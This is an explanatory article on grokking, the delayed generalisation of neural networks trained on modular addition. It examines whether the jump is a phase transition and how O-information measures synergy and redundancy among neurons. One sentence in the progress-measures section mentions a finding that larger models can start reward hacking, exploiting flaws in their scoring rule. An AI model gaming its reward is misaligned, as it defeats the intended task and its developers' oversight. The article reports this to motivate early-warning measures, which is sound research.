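# Information-theoretic progress measures and whether sudden generalisation in neural networks is a phase transition

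## Delayed generalisation, progress measures and phase transitions

Grokking is generalisation that arrives long after a neural network has fitted its training data. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps so that the network's outputs on a set of example questions move closer to the right answers. Accuracy on these examples (training accuracy) and accuracy on other questions (test accuracy) normally rise more or less together. In grokking, training accuracy reaches 100% early, while test accuracy stays near the level of guessing for a long time and then climbs to near 100% comparatively quickly. Many papers call that climb a phase transition, which has a strict meaning in physics. Researchers disagree about whether the strict meaning applies, and some of the evidence on both sides comes from information theory,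 the mathematics of uncertainty.

### Grokking on modular addition

The standard test task is modular addition, in which the network is given a and b and must output (a + b) mod p, the remainder after dividing the sum by p, where p is usually a prime. With p = 97, for example, 60 + 50 gives 13, and there are 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible sums. An experimenter trains the network on a random fraction of them, say 40% (about 3,760), and tests it on the rest. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no hint that 5 lies between 4 and 6. It can get every training sum right by memorising the answers, but it would still have to guess on the other 5,600 or so, with about a 1% chance of being right each time, while a network that has learned the rule would get all of them right.

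Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the effect in *Grokking*. The team, mostly at OpenAI, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on tables of operations mod 97, such as addition. According to Quanta Magazine (2024), they discovered the effect by accident when they left a small network training far past the usual stopping point. Their best-known curve is for modular division, with half of the table used for training. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but test accuracy barely moved before step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up. The team chose the settings for this extreme case to show how late generalisation can start. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks on modular addition with p = 113, using 30% of the sums for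 training, and test accuracy rose after around 10,000 passes through the training set.

The length of the delay depends on several settings, including the amount of data. On a related task (composing permutations of five objects), Power and colleagues found that near a training fraction of 25–30%, removing 1% of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. If 1% here means one percentage point, the median time grows by a factor of five to eight as the training fraction falls from 30% to 25%. With plenty of data, the delay shrinks and the two accuracy curves stay close together.

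Weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks a network's weights, also matters, as does the size of the weights at the start. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, proposed a simple account of both. Let w be the overall size of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). Above some critical size w_c, solutions that fit the training data are everywhere, but the ones that generalise sit close to w_c. A network that starts with large weights quickly finds a memorising solution nearby. There the training error is almost zero, so it hardly pushes the weights any further, and only weight decay is left to move them. If the decay rate is γ, the size falls roughly as

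w(t) ≈ w₀ e^(−γt),

where w₀ is the starting size, and it reaches w_c after a time

t ≈ ln(w₀ / w_c) / γ.

Halving the weight decay should then double the delay. Liu and colleagues checked this on a small network trained to imitate another. With initial weights at twice the standard scale, the number of steps to 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to the weight decay, while the number of steps to 95% training accuracy did not depend on it. With initial weights at half the standard scale, the network generalised quickly at every weight decay tested. They also produced grokking in handwritten digit recognition, which does not normally show it, by enlarging the initial weights and cutting the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000.

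The formula gives an infinite delay at zero weight decay. This fits the networks of Nanda and colleagues, which failed to grok without weight decay or some other regularisation, but not the million-step run of Power and colleagues, which generalised without weight decay. Liu and colleagues allow that the training procedure itself may also shrink the weights, though more weakly. Experimenters can still lengthen or shorten the delay, and recent work tries to predict its length. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), for example, fits a power law for the time at which generalisation starts, using 384 combinations of settings.

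### Entropy and mutual information inside a network

Entropy, written H, is the uncertainty of a variable in bits. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), then

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has only 0.47 bits, since its outcome is mostly predictable.

Mutual information, written I, is how many bits knowing one variable removes from the uncertainty about another:

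I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y),

where H(X, Y) is the entropy of the pair. Take two fair coins that agree 90% of the time. Before seeing either, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about the second coin. After seeing the first, the observer faces a 90/10 bet, which is worth 0.47 bits. So the coins share about 0.53 bits.

In a trained network, the random choice of an input plays the part of the coin. The weights are fixed, so the same a and b always produce the same internal activity. If one of the 9,409 sums is picked at random, however, each neuron's activation (the number it outputs) becomes a random variable, whose distribution is the spread of its values over the inputs. Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, take this approach with a network of 250 hidden neurons. They list each neuron's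 activations, one per input, and estimate entropies from those lists. Repeating the calculation at successive points in training gives a curve, which rises or falls because the weights have changed between points.

The task shows why it may not be enough to consider variables in pairs. The correct answer takes 97 equally likely values, so its entropy is log₂ 97 ≈ 6.6 bits. Knowing only a or only b removes none of that uncertainty, because the sum is still equally likely to be any of the 97 values. Knowing both removes all 6.6 bits. This is synergy, which is information available only from several variables together. Redundancy is information that several variables share, so any one of them supplies it. Clauw and colleagues use a quantity called O-information to track the balance between synergy and redundancy among neurons.

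Other studies use different sources of randomness. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, train 50 networks from different random starting weights and look at the variation across them. This variation shows how training runs differ, but not how the neurons of one network depend on each other.

### Progress measures

During the plateau, test accuracy barely indicates that the network is about to generalise. A progress measure is a number computed during training that tracks the growth of an ability, ideally before test accuracy shows it. The idea comes from Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*. They trained networks to report whether a few hidden positions in a string of bits contain an odd or even number of ones. The error stayed flat for a long time and then fell fast. They asked whether some scalar function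 of the training state (in practice, the current weights) would predict the time left until success.

Later authors define progress measures more strictly. Nanda and colleagues say that a progress measure should come before the jump, vary more smoothly than it, and be causally linked to it. Clauw and colleagues also include causation in their definition. Causation is a much stronger requirement than prediction. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause one.

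People want such measures partly for early warning, because larger models sometimes acquire abilities abruptly, some of them unwanted. Nanda and colleagues cite a finding that 30% more parameters can be enough for a model to start reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in its scoring rule instead of doing the intended task. A measure that rose smoothly before such a change would give developers time to react. People also want to understand what the network is doing during the plateau, which a good measure should reveal.

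The measures that Nanda and colleagues built serve the second purpose better than the first. The researchers had to work out by hand the algorithm their network used for modular addition, and the measures apply only to that task. They also say they have no general way to predict when the jump will happen. Clauw and colleagues turned to information theory largely to avoid the manual work, since an experimenter can estimate entropies without knowing anything about the algorithm.

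### Phase transitions and crossovers

Water turns from liquid to ice when its temperature falls below 0 °C. Temperature is the control parameter here, the quantity an experimenter varies to bring about the change. An order parameter is a quantity that is small in one phase and large in the other. For a magnet, it is the magnetisation, which measures how far the atoms' magnetic moments line up. Above a critical temperature, equal numbers of them point up and down, so the magnetisation is zero. Below it, a majority point the same way.

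A phase transition is a change in a system's collective state that becomes perfectly sharp as the system grows without limit. The last clause carries most of the weight. Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, explains it with the Ising model, a simplified magnet of N atoms that each point up or down. Its thermal properties follow from a sum over all 2^N arrangements of the atoms,

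Z = Σ e^(−E/T),

where E is the energy of an arrangement and T the temperature. Each term is positive and changes smoothly with T. A finite number of such terms adds up to something smooth, and taking the logarithm, which gives the free energy, introduces no corner or jump either. So a finite magnet has no exact transition at any temperature above zero. Only an infinite sum can produce one. In a real magnet the number of atoms is so large that nobody can see the rounding.

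Kadanoff distinguishes two types of phase transition. In a first-order transition, the order parameter jumps, as the density of water does when it boils. In a continuous transition, it grows from zero without a jump, as magnetisation does when a magnet cools through its critical temperature with no external field.

A crossover is a fast change that stays smooth however large the system becomes. For example, Ising solved the Ising model for atoms along a line and found no phase transition, even for an infinitely long line. At low temperature, a small change in an external magnetic field can still flip most of the atoms, which looks abrupt on a plot. But past a certain length, adding atoms doesn't make the curve any steeper.

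A single steep curve is therefore not enough to distinguish a phase transition from a crossover. Bi and colleagues complain that grokking researchers have often fitted an S-shaped curve to one training run and declared a transition. The remedy is finite-size scaling, which measures how a change sharpens as system size increases. A more basic worry is that Kadanoff's argument concerns systems in thermal equilibrium. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) relays a warning from the physicist Yasaman Bahri and colleagues that deep learning operates far from equilibrium. On their view, "phase transition" is a metaphor, though a useful one, for a qualitative change in how training proceeds.

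### Training time and control parameters

A phase transition occurs as a control parameter varies, whereas grokking is usually shown as a jump over training time with every setting held constant. A jump over training time doesn't imply a jump as a control parameter varies, or vice versa.

For example, very pure water in a freezer at −5 °C can stay liquid for hours and then freeze within seconds. The freezing is sudden in time, although the temperature has not changed. Finding that the transition between liquid and ice lies at 0 °C requires varying the temperature, not just timing the freezing.

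The equivalent experiment for grokking is to choose a control parameter, train a separate network at each value of it, and compare the networks at the end of training. Bi and colleagues vary the fraction of sums used for training. They train each network for up to 40,000 steps and measure its internal representations only in the final stretch. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), a theoretical study of how transformers learn to copy, also uses the amount of training data as its main control parameter.

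A boundary between "generalises" and "never generalises" may still partly reflect how long the experimenter trained the network. The delay grows so quickly as data becomes scarce that a network that would generalise at step one million looks like a permanent memoriser to anyone who stops at 40,000. The term "control parameter" is also used more loosely. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) applies it to the overall size of the weights, but measures its effect on how long the transition takes, and a setting can lengthen a delay even if there are no separate phases.

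Two other papers try to connect the plots. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) compares jumps during training with changes in which region of weights is statistically preferred given the data. It conjectures that every jump during training corresponds to a change of this statistical kind. The reverse does not hold, because training may never cross between two regions that are far apart or separated by a high barrier. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) goes further and treats training time as the control parameter and p as the system size. It predicts that the window of time in which the change happens narrows in proportion to p^(−1/ν), where ν is a constant to estimate. Time is therefore not ruled out as a control parameter in principle, but a claim of this type still requires training networks at many values of p.

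Researchers hold three main positions on what the jump is. Clauw and colleagues hold that it is an emergent phase transition caused by synergistic interactions among neurons. Nanda and colleagues hold that the network learns the general rule gradually while accuracy, which counts only correct answers, stays flat. The third position is that the network first memorises, then slowly compresses what it has stored, and generalises once the simpler solution has replaced the memorised one.

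## How synergy and redundancy between neurons are measured

### Dependence that pairs do not show

Mutual information measures the dependence between two variables at a time. Taken in pairs, a, b and their sum mod 97 look unrelated, although any two of them determine the third. The smallest example of this kind is addition mod 2, or exclusive-or, which is 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. If Z₁ and Z₂ are bits recording two fair coin tosses and Z₃ is their exclusive-or, each pair has zero mutual information. But the triple has only 2 bits of entropy, while three independent fair bits would have 3, and a table of pairwise mutual informations would not show this difference.

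This is synergy in its pure form. For pure redundancy, let all three bits be copies of a single coin toss.

Neurons in a real network usually show both synergy and redundancy, and there is more than one way to measure the mixture. Varley (2026), in *The many faces of multivariate information*, notes that mutual information has no unique extension to three or more variables. Several formulas agree for two variables but can differ for larger groups.

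### O-information

Two of these extensions are the total correlation C and the dual total correlation B. For a group of n variables Z = (Z₁, …, Zₙ),

C = Σ H(Zⱼ) − H(Z),

B = H(Z) − Σ H(Zⱼ | all the others).

C is the entropy the variables would have if they were independent, minus the entropy they actually have. In B, the term H(Zⱼ | all the others) is the uncertainty that remains about Zⱼ once the other variables are known. Subtracting these terms from the joint entropy leaves the entropy that two or more variables share.

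For two variables, C and B both equal the mutual information. For three copies of a fair bit, C = 3 − 1 = 2 and B = 1 − 0 = 1. For two independent bits with their exclusive-or, C = 3 − 2 = 1 and B = 2 − 0 = 2. So C is larger in the redundant case and B in the synergistic one. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*, proposed using the difference, C − B, which they named the O-information and wrote as Ω. Since H(Zⱼ | all the others) equals H(Z) − H(Z without Zⱼ), the difference works out to

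Ω = (n − 2) H(Z) + Σ [H(Zⱼ) − H(Z without Zⱼ)].

A positive Ω means that redundancy dominates, and a negative Ω means that synergy does.

Take the three copies first. The whole group has 1 bit of entropy, each member has 1 bit, and each pair has 1 bit:

Ω = (3 − 2) × 1 + 3 × (1 − 1) = +1.

In the exclusive-or case the whole group has 2 bits, each member has 1 bit, and each pair has 2 bits, because any two of the three are independent:

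Ω = (3 − 2) × 2 + 3 × (1 − 2) = −1.

With only two variables, Ω is always 0. The factor n − 2 vanishes, and "Z without Z₁" is just Z₂, so

Ω = 0 + [H(Z₁) − H(Z₂)] + [H(Z₂) − H(Z₁)] = 0.

Two neurons can therefore be perfectly correlated and still have zero O-information. In larger groups, however, pairwise correlations can affect Ω. The three copies, for example, are correlated in every pair and have an Ω of +1. Rosas and colleagues prove that pairwise dependence gives Ω = 0 when the pairs do not overlap, and note that overlapping pairs can make Ω positive or negative.

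They also prove that for n bits Ω lies between −(n − 2) and n − 2. Only n copies of a fair bit reach the maximum, and only n − 1 independent fair bits together with their parity (whether they contain an odd or even number of ones) reach the minimum. For variables with m possible values, addition mod m also reaches the minimum. If a and b are random, the three variables a, b and (a + b) mod 97 have Ω = −log₂ 97 ≈ −6.6 bits, the lowest value possible for three 97-valued variables. The grokking task is therefore as synergistic as a task of its size can be. The neurons of a network that solves it need not have a negative Ω among themselves, since they could all hold copies of the answer.

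An older measure, interaction information, agrees with Ω for three variables (up to a sign convention), but for four it can fail to distinguish redundancy from synergy. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, showed that it gives the same value to four copies of a bit, which are redundant, and to three independent bits with their parity, which are synergistic. Ω is +2 for the copies and −2 for the bits with their parity.

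### Partial information decomposition

Williams and Beer wanted more than a better-behaved balance. Their partial information decomposition separates the information that some variables (the sources) carry about another variable (the target) into parts that are never negative. With two sources X₁ and X₂ and a target Y there are four parts: redundancy (Red), which either source supplies; the unique information of each source (Unq₁ and Unq₂); and synergy (Syn), which only the two sources together supply. The parts have to satisfy

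I(X₁; Y) = Red + Unq₁,

I(X₂; Y) = Red + Unq₂,

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = Red + Unq₁ + Unq₂ + Syn.

The three quantities on the left can be estimated from data. As Riedl and Rosas (2026) point out in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, this leaves three equations with four unknowns. One of the unknowns, usually the redundancy, must be defined separately, and the other three then follow.

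The choice can matter a lot. In an example adapted from Williams and Beer, Y is a light that is equally likely to be red, green or blue. Detector X₁ fires only for red, and detector X₂ fires only for green. Each detector alone gives 0.918 bits of information about the colour. Together they identify it, giving log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits.

Williams and Beer define redundancy by taking, for each colour, the smaller of the two amounts of information that the detectors provide about it, then averaging over colours. When the light is blue, neither detector fires, and each silence rules out one colour of three, which provides log₂ 3 − log₂ 2 ≈ 0.585 bits. When it is red, the first detector identifies the colour but the second only rules out green, so the smaller amount is again 0.585 bits. The same is true for green, with the detectors' roles swapped. The redundancy is therefore 0.585 bits, which leaves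 0.333 bits of unique information for each detector and 0.333 bits of synergy.

A common alternative sets the redundancy equal to the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y). For the same data, this gives 0.918 bits of redundancy, no unique information and 0.667 bits of synergy, twice the earlier figure. According to Riedl and Rosas, this alternative is standard for normally distributed variables but may be unsuitable elsewhere. They think no definition is preferable in every case, because some of the properties researchers want are incompatible. The review *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026) also concludes that there is no agreed decomposition for a general number of variables.

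Another obstacle is that the number of parts grows faster than exponentially with the number of sources. Adding sources introduces mixed terms, such as information available either from X₁ alone or from X₂ and X₃ together. Williams and Beer count 4 parts for two sources, 18 for three, 166 for four and 7,579 for five. For eight sources there are more than 5 × 10²². Riedl and Rosas put the practical limit at about five variables, so a layer of 250 neurons is far too large to decompose this way.

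### What O-information gives up

In the detector example, both definitions of redundancy give the same difference between redundancy and synergy, about 0.25 bits. The difference must be the same because adding the first two equations and subtracting the third cancels the unique parts and leaves Red − Syn. For three variables this difference equals Ω, so O-information can be computed without a redundancy function. The calculation uses only 2n + 1 entropies (one for the whole group, n for the members and n for the group with one member left out), or 21 for a group of ten.

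However, Ω measures only the net balance between redundancy and synergy. Rosas and colleagues show that the values of independent groups add up, so three copies of one coin toss alongside an unrelated exclusive-or triple give +1 − 1 = 0, the same value as six independent coins. *Heterophily as a generative mechanism for self-organized synergistic interdependencies* (2026) explains that a value near zero can mean either that there is little dependence of any kind or that strong effects cancel. Similarly, if Ω falls during training, synergy may have grown or redundancy may have shrunk.

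O-information also has no target, whereas a partial information decomposition measures synergy about one, such as the correct answer. Ω treats all its variables alike. Rosas and colleagues consider this an advantage, and Bounoua, Franzese and Michiardi (2024), in *SΩI*, agree that dividing a system into sources and a target can be artificial. But the division is fairly natural for a network learning a task. If the variables are neurons and the answer is not among them, Ω describes how the neurons' activations vary together across inputs, regardless of whether this pattern helps to compute (a + b) mod 97. Riedl and Rosas set a stricter standard for emergence, requiring the system to carry synergistic information about an outcome relevant to the task.

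### Entropies from ranks and correlations

The coin examples had known probabilities, but a neuron's activation is a continuous number with an unknown distribution, so researchers have to estimate its entropy from samples. One way is to sort the values into bins and count them, but ten variables with ten bins each have 10¹⁰ possible combinations, and the full table of sums mod 97 supplies only 9,409 samples.

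Ince, Giordano and colleagues (2016), in *A statistical framework for neuroimaging data analysis based on mutual information*, developed a method for brain recordings that needs less computation. It relies on the copula, the part of a joint distribution that describes how the variables are linked, regardless of how each one is distributed by itself. Mutual information depends only on the copula, so stretching or squeezing each variable doesn't change it as long as the variable's values stay in the same order.

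The Gaussian copula estimate stretches every variable into a normal distribution (also called a Gaussian):

1. Rank the N values of a variable from 1 to N and divide each rank by N + 1, which gives numbers between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each of these numbers with the point on the standard normal curve that has that fraction of the curve's area to its left. With 9,409 samples, the middle value becomes 0 and the highest becomes about 3.7.
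3. After doing this for every variable, compute the matrix K of correlations between them.
4. Treat the variables as jointly normal, so that the entropy of k of them is

H = ½ log₂ [(2πe)ᵏ |K|],

where |K| is the determinant of their correlation matrix. The determinant is 1 when the variables are uncorrelated and falls towards 0 as they become predictable from each other. For two variables with correlation r it is 1 − r², which gives a mutual information of −½ log₂(1 − r²). A correlation of 0.8 is worth 0.74 bits.

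When these entropies go into the formula for Ω, the constants cancel. A single variable has a determinant of 1, whose logarithm is 0, so what remains is

Ω = ½ [(n − 2) log₂ |K| − Σ log₂ |K₋ⱼ|],

where K₋ⱼ is K without its j-th row and column. The whole calculation thus comes down to a few log-determinants.

If three neurons all have correlations of 0.8 with each other, then |K| = 0.104 and each pair has a determinant of 0.36, so Ω ≈ +0.58 bits and redundancy dominates. If instead the first two neurons are uncorrelated and the third follows their sum, plus some noise, with a correlation of 0.6 to each, then |K| = 0.28 and the three pairs have determinants of 1, 0.64 and 0.64. Now Ω ≈ −0.27 bits and synergy dominates, because the third neuron depends on the sum of the other two, so the first predicts it better when the second is also known.

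The shortcut in step 4 assumes that correlations capture all of the dependence, which they may not. For example, the exclusive-or triple has no pairwise correlations, so its estimated Ω would be 0. Ince and colleagues show that for mutual information, the estimate is a lower bound, apart from sampling error. That suits their purpose, which is to test whether a dependence exists. But Ω subtracts one kind of dependence from another, so its estimate can be too high or too low. Other estimators avoid the assumption. Bounoua and colleagues, for example, train a neural network to estimate Ω without requiring normal distributions, but this takes much more computation than calculating a determinant.

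### From 250 neurons to two curves

Before studying grokking, Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia (2022) used O-information to analyse a trained classifier in *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance*. They found that redundancy dominated its first layer and synergy its last. When they retrained a synergistic sub-network, performance hardly changed. This work examined a network after training, but to study grokking they needed measurements throughout training.

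The grokking network learns addition mod 97 with two layers and ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero. At each measurement, Clauw and colleagues start from a table of activations with a row for each of the 250 hidden neurons and a column for each sample. The paper doesn't specify whether the samples are training sums, test sums or both. The choice could affect the curves, since the network performs so differently on the two sets during the plateau.

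The next step is to reduce the number of variables, because a set of 250 neurons has 2²⁵⁰ subsets, or about 10⁷⁵. Even 30 variables have about a billion. In *THOI*, Belloli, Mediano and colleagues (2025) needed 5.8 hours on a laptop to compute Ω for all subsets of three or more of 30 variables, even with software designed for speed. Clauw and colleagues instead sort the 250 neurons into 10 groups by agglomerative clustering, which starts with each neuron in its own group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups until 10 remain. They use the standard settings of a common software library and acknowledge that the grouping may not fully capture the network's structure.

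The paper does not explain how it combines the neurons in each group into one variable. The natural guess is that it averages their activations, which would give ten rows of numbers and a 10 × 10 correlation matrix. But the entropy formula also works for blocks of several neurons, so one could instead keep all 250 rows and treat each group as a block. The two methods would generally give different values of Ω, so anyone trying to reproduce the curves would first have to find out which one was used.

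Ten variables are few enough that Clauw and colleagues can easily compute Ω for all 1,013 subsets of 2 to 10 groups, estimating the entropies with the Gaussian copula method. Ω is zero by definition for the 45 pairs, so only the other 968 subsets can have a nonzero value. The researchers take the lowest Ω as the network's synergy at that point in training and the highest as its redundancy.

Both numbers are therefore extremes. One comes from the subset of groups in the layer most dominated by synergy, and the other from the subset most dominated by redundancy. These are usually different subsets, so the two numbers can rise together even though Ω for any single subset is a net balance between synergy and redundancy. The subsets that give these extremes can also change between measurements. Because the search includes pairs, for which Ω is always 0, the lowest Ω can't be above 0 and the highest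 can't be below it.

Finally, Clauw and colleagues rescale both series to run from 0 to 1 and invert the synergy series, so that a more negative Ω appears as a higher point on the plot. They identify distinct phases before generalisation in these curves. Rescaling makes it easy to compare when the curves rise and fall, but it removes the units. A synergy series that moved from −0.01 to −0.02 bits would look the same as one that moved from −1 to −2 bits, and the network does not necessarily have equal amounts of synergy and redundancy where the two curves cross.

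## The case for an emergent phase transition

### A subnetwork that arises from interactions

Clauw and colleagues propose that a network groks when interactions among many neurons produce a subnetwork that can generalise. On their account, the neurons of a memorising network detect simple patterns more or less independently. Those patterns are not enough to answer an unseen sum until the network learns to combine them. Once it does, the neurons together can do something that none of them could do alone, and test accuracy rises quickly.

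If this is right, many progress measures would miss the cause. Neither the total size of the weights nor measurements of single neurons show which neurons work together, and pairwise mutual information would miss a group that behaves like the exclusive-or triple. Clauw and colleagues similarly criticise the measures that Nanda and colleagues derived from their network's algorithm. They argue that identifying components by hand is open to bias and leaves out the interactions between components. They want interpretability research to move from "reductionism" to "emergentism", studying the properties that arise when components interact.

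They treat other explanations of grokking, such as late feature learning, sparsity and compression, as incomplete rather than wrong. Emergent systems often have these properties too, but in their view none of the explanations describes how the parts relate to the whole.

Theory also gives a reason to expect synergy in networks that generalise. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) compares two functions that share the same amount of information with noisy training data, and derives a tighter limit on the gap between training and test error for the more synergistic one. But this result concerns synergy between a function's inputs, so it supports the general idea more than the mechanism Clauw and colleagues propose.

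If their account is right, synergy should rise before test accuracy does, and settings that speed up generalisation should also make synergy rise earlier. The synergistic neurons should also be able to generalise without the others. The experiments address all three predictions.

### Five phases at low weight decay

Clauw and colleagues kept the network simple to limit confounding factors. It has 194 inputs, 97 for each of the two numbers, and a 1 in each set of 97 marks the number's value. The inputs feed 250 hidden ReLU neurons, and a second layer of weights turns their activations into a score for each possible answer. They trained the network on 40% of the sums mod 97, using all of these training sums at every step (full-batch training). They used a learning rate of 0.03 with AdamW, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight and applies weight decay separately.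 For each experiment, they trained five networks from different random starting weights.

They then tracked synergy and redundancy among ten groups of hidden neurons, and the size of the most synergistic subset. At a weight decay of 0.1, they divided training into five phases, in the sense of stages of training. They appear to have identified the phases by eye, since they give no numerical rule for where one ends and the next begins. Test loss, in the table below, is a graded measure of error on unseen sums, and it grows when the network is confidently wrong.

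| Phase | Synergy | Redundancy | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature learning | Low | High | None reported |
| Emergence | Rises quickly | Falls quickly | The most synergistic subset grows and test loss peaks |
| Divergence | Falls | Falls | The subset shrinks and test loss has a small peak |
| Delayed emergence | Rises quickly | Rises quickly | The subset grows |
| Decoupling | Falls | Rises | Test accuracy rises |

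Clauw and colleagues interpret the high redundancy at the start as a sign that many neurons are picking up similar basic patterns. In the emergence phase, the network begins to combine these patterns. With weak weight decay, they suggest, the first attempt to combine them fails because there are too few useful features, and the network overfits. They suspect that weak weight decay makes the loss landscape (the error as a function of all the weights) hard to search. The second attempt succeeds. By the decoupling phase, the network has found a subnetwork that generalises, and it removes unnecessary interactions.

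The curves support the timing in this account but little else. The researchers did not identify the features that the neurons supposedly combine, and they leave a study of the loss landscape to future work. A rise in synergy can't be sufficient for generalisation, because generalisation doesn't follow the first rise. Test accuracy also climbs while synergy is falling, so the two do not simply rise together. This is compatible with their account as long as the cooperating group forms before the climb and the network trims it afterwards.

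### Stronger weight decay and larger initial weights

At a weight decay of 2.0, the divergence and delayed emergence phases disappear. The network goes straight from feature learning to a single emergence phase, with a higher peak in synergy and a larger synergistic subset. Decoupling follows immediately, then a "finalizing" phase in which both measures barely change. Test accuracy rises sooner and more steeply. Clauw and colleagues suggest this might be because weight decay reduces the number of active features, which would favour robust features that neurons share, or because it smooths the loss landscape and makes good combinations easier to find.

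A simpler explanation for the shorter delay is that stronger weight decay shrinks the weights faster. In the common PyTorch version of AdamW, each step multiplies every weight by 1 minus the product of the learning rate and the weight decay. At a learning rate of 0.03, this factor is 0.997 for a weight decay of 0.1 and 0.94 for a weight decay of 2.0, so the weights shrink about 20 times as fast at the higher setting. If the delay is mostly the time the weights take to shrink to a critical size, as Liu, Michaud and Tegmark argue, then stronger weight decay should make it much shorter regardless of any change in synergy. The emergence phase could then be a by-product of the faster shrinking.

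Another experiment partly addresses this worry. Clauw and colleagues turned weight decay off, multiplied the initial weights by 8 and held the overall size of the weights constant during training. They also set the last layer's initial weights to zero to keep training stable. This network also generalised after a short delay, with a steep rise in test accuracy, and went directly to an emergence phase. So the phase can occur when the weights are not shrinking overall. However, the two measures changed differently this time, with redundancy dropping rapidly first and synergy rising only after a delay. The researchers guess that large initial weights put the network in a region of the loss landscape where solutions are easier to find.

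### Early peaks and isolated subnetworks

Clauw and colleagues next asked if synergy early in training indicates whether a network will grok. They compared weight decays of 0.1, 2, 10 and 50, and, without weight decay, initial weights at 1, 8 and 50 times the standard scale. Networks generalised at weight decays of 0.1 and 2 and at a scale of 8, and all three had an early peak in synergy. Networks with the other four settings never generalised. Synergy stayed lower at weight decays of 10 and 50, and at scales of 1 and 50 it dropped rapidly and did not recover.

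The comparison is a weaker test than it looks, because networks under very strong weight decay may be unable to fit their training data. With a weight decay of 10, the PyTorch rule would remove 30% of every weight at each step. With a weight decay of 50, it would multiply every weight by −0.5 before the gradient had any effect, reversing its sign and halving its size. If these networks could not fit their training data, low synergy would show only that they had learned very little. Comparing networks that all memorise but do not all go on to generalise would be more informative. The result also concerns whether a network will grok, not when. Clauw and colleagues say that an early peak "might be indicative of grokking" and that they would need more models and statistical tests to confirm it.

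Their most direct test of causation was to train synergistic subnetworks alone. They kept the neurons with high synergy during the emergence phase and set all the others to zero. They also trained the complementary subnetwork of the remaining neurons. With a weight decay of 2.0, the synergistic subnetwork grokked in fewer steps than the full network. With initial weights scaled by 8, it took about as long. With a weight decay of 0.1, for which they chose the neurons during delayed emergence, its final performance was about the same as the full network's, but its test accuracy rose less suddenly.

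This would be good evidence if the complementary subnetworks had done much worse, but Clauw and colleagues say the contrast is "not that large" in the networks that went directly to an emergence phase. They blame the clustering, which may have put neurons in the wrong groups. Alternatively, many different subsets of the 250 neurons may be able to learn modular addition, in which case choosing the synergistic ones would make little difference. Training random subsets of the same size would help distinguish these explanations.

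Clauw and colleagues had already used that control in their 2022 work on digit recognition. Across 20 networks, retrained synergistic subnetworks lost less accuracy than random ones. Choosing neurons by their individual mutual information with the label was about as bad as choosing at random, as one would expect if the useful information is in combinations of neurons. That study included the correct label among the variables, so the synergy it measured was partly about the label, whereas the grokking study measures synergy among the neurons only.

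The grokking paper also contains some errors. Clauw and colleagues give the low weight decay as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 everywhere else. They describe an initial scale of 5 as too high, although a scale of 8 worked. The plot shows 50, which makes more sense. A sentence about the complementary subnetwork at low weight decay ends before giving the result. Clauw and colleagues presented the paper at a 2024 workshop on mechanistic interpretability and call the work preliminary. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists no fuller version.

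### A general criterion for emergence

Riedl and Rosas (October 2026) argue more broadly for using synergy as a test of emergence. They count behaviour as emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for its task. This criterion does not depend on how anyone scores performance. In a grokking network, the parts might be neurons and the outcome the correct sum. An experimenter can estimate how much information the neurons jointly carry about the answer without deciding what counts as a pass, so the objection that some apparently emergent abilities are artefacts of the metric does not apply.

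To test for emergence, they use a theory that *Reconciling emergences* (2020) introduced and that Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021) review in *Greater than the parts*. Let X be the current state of all the parts, V some feature of the whole computed from X, and X′ and V′ their values some time later. V can't contain any information that the parts together lack, but it may predict the future better than any single part does, and the theory counts this as emergence.

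For example, two bits, X₁ and X₂, change at random at every step, except that their parity V stays the same. If they match now, they will match at the next step, and if they differ now, they will still differ. Knowing only one bit gives no information about the next state. Knowing both gives 1 bit of information, because it rules out two of the four possible states. Knowing V alone gives the same information, so V is an emergent feature.

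The first test that Riedl and Rosas describe is for emergence capacity, the ability of a system to have any emergent feature at all. For each pair of parts, the experimenter estimates the synergy

Syn(Xᵢ, Xⱼ; Xᵢ′, Xⱼ′),

which is information about the pair's future that neither part supplies alone. The usual summary is the median over all pairs. In the example there is only one pair, and its synergy is 1 bit. This test does not require choosing V, but it misses synergy that involves three or more parts at once.

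If the experimenter has a particular feature in mind, the unique information criterion asks whether

Un(V; X′ | X) > 0,

that is, whether V predicts something about the future that the individual parts do not. The parity passes with 1 bit. A stricter version also rules out predictions from small groups of parts. Riedl and Rosas consider this the most rigorous test, but it requires the full joint statistics of the parts, which are hard to estimate in a large system.

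The third test, which they call the practical criterion, uses only mutual informations:

Ψ = I(V; V′) − Σ I(Xₖ; V′).

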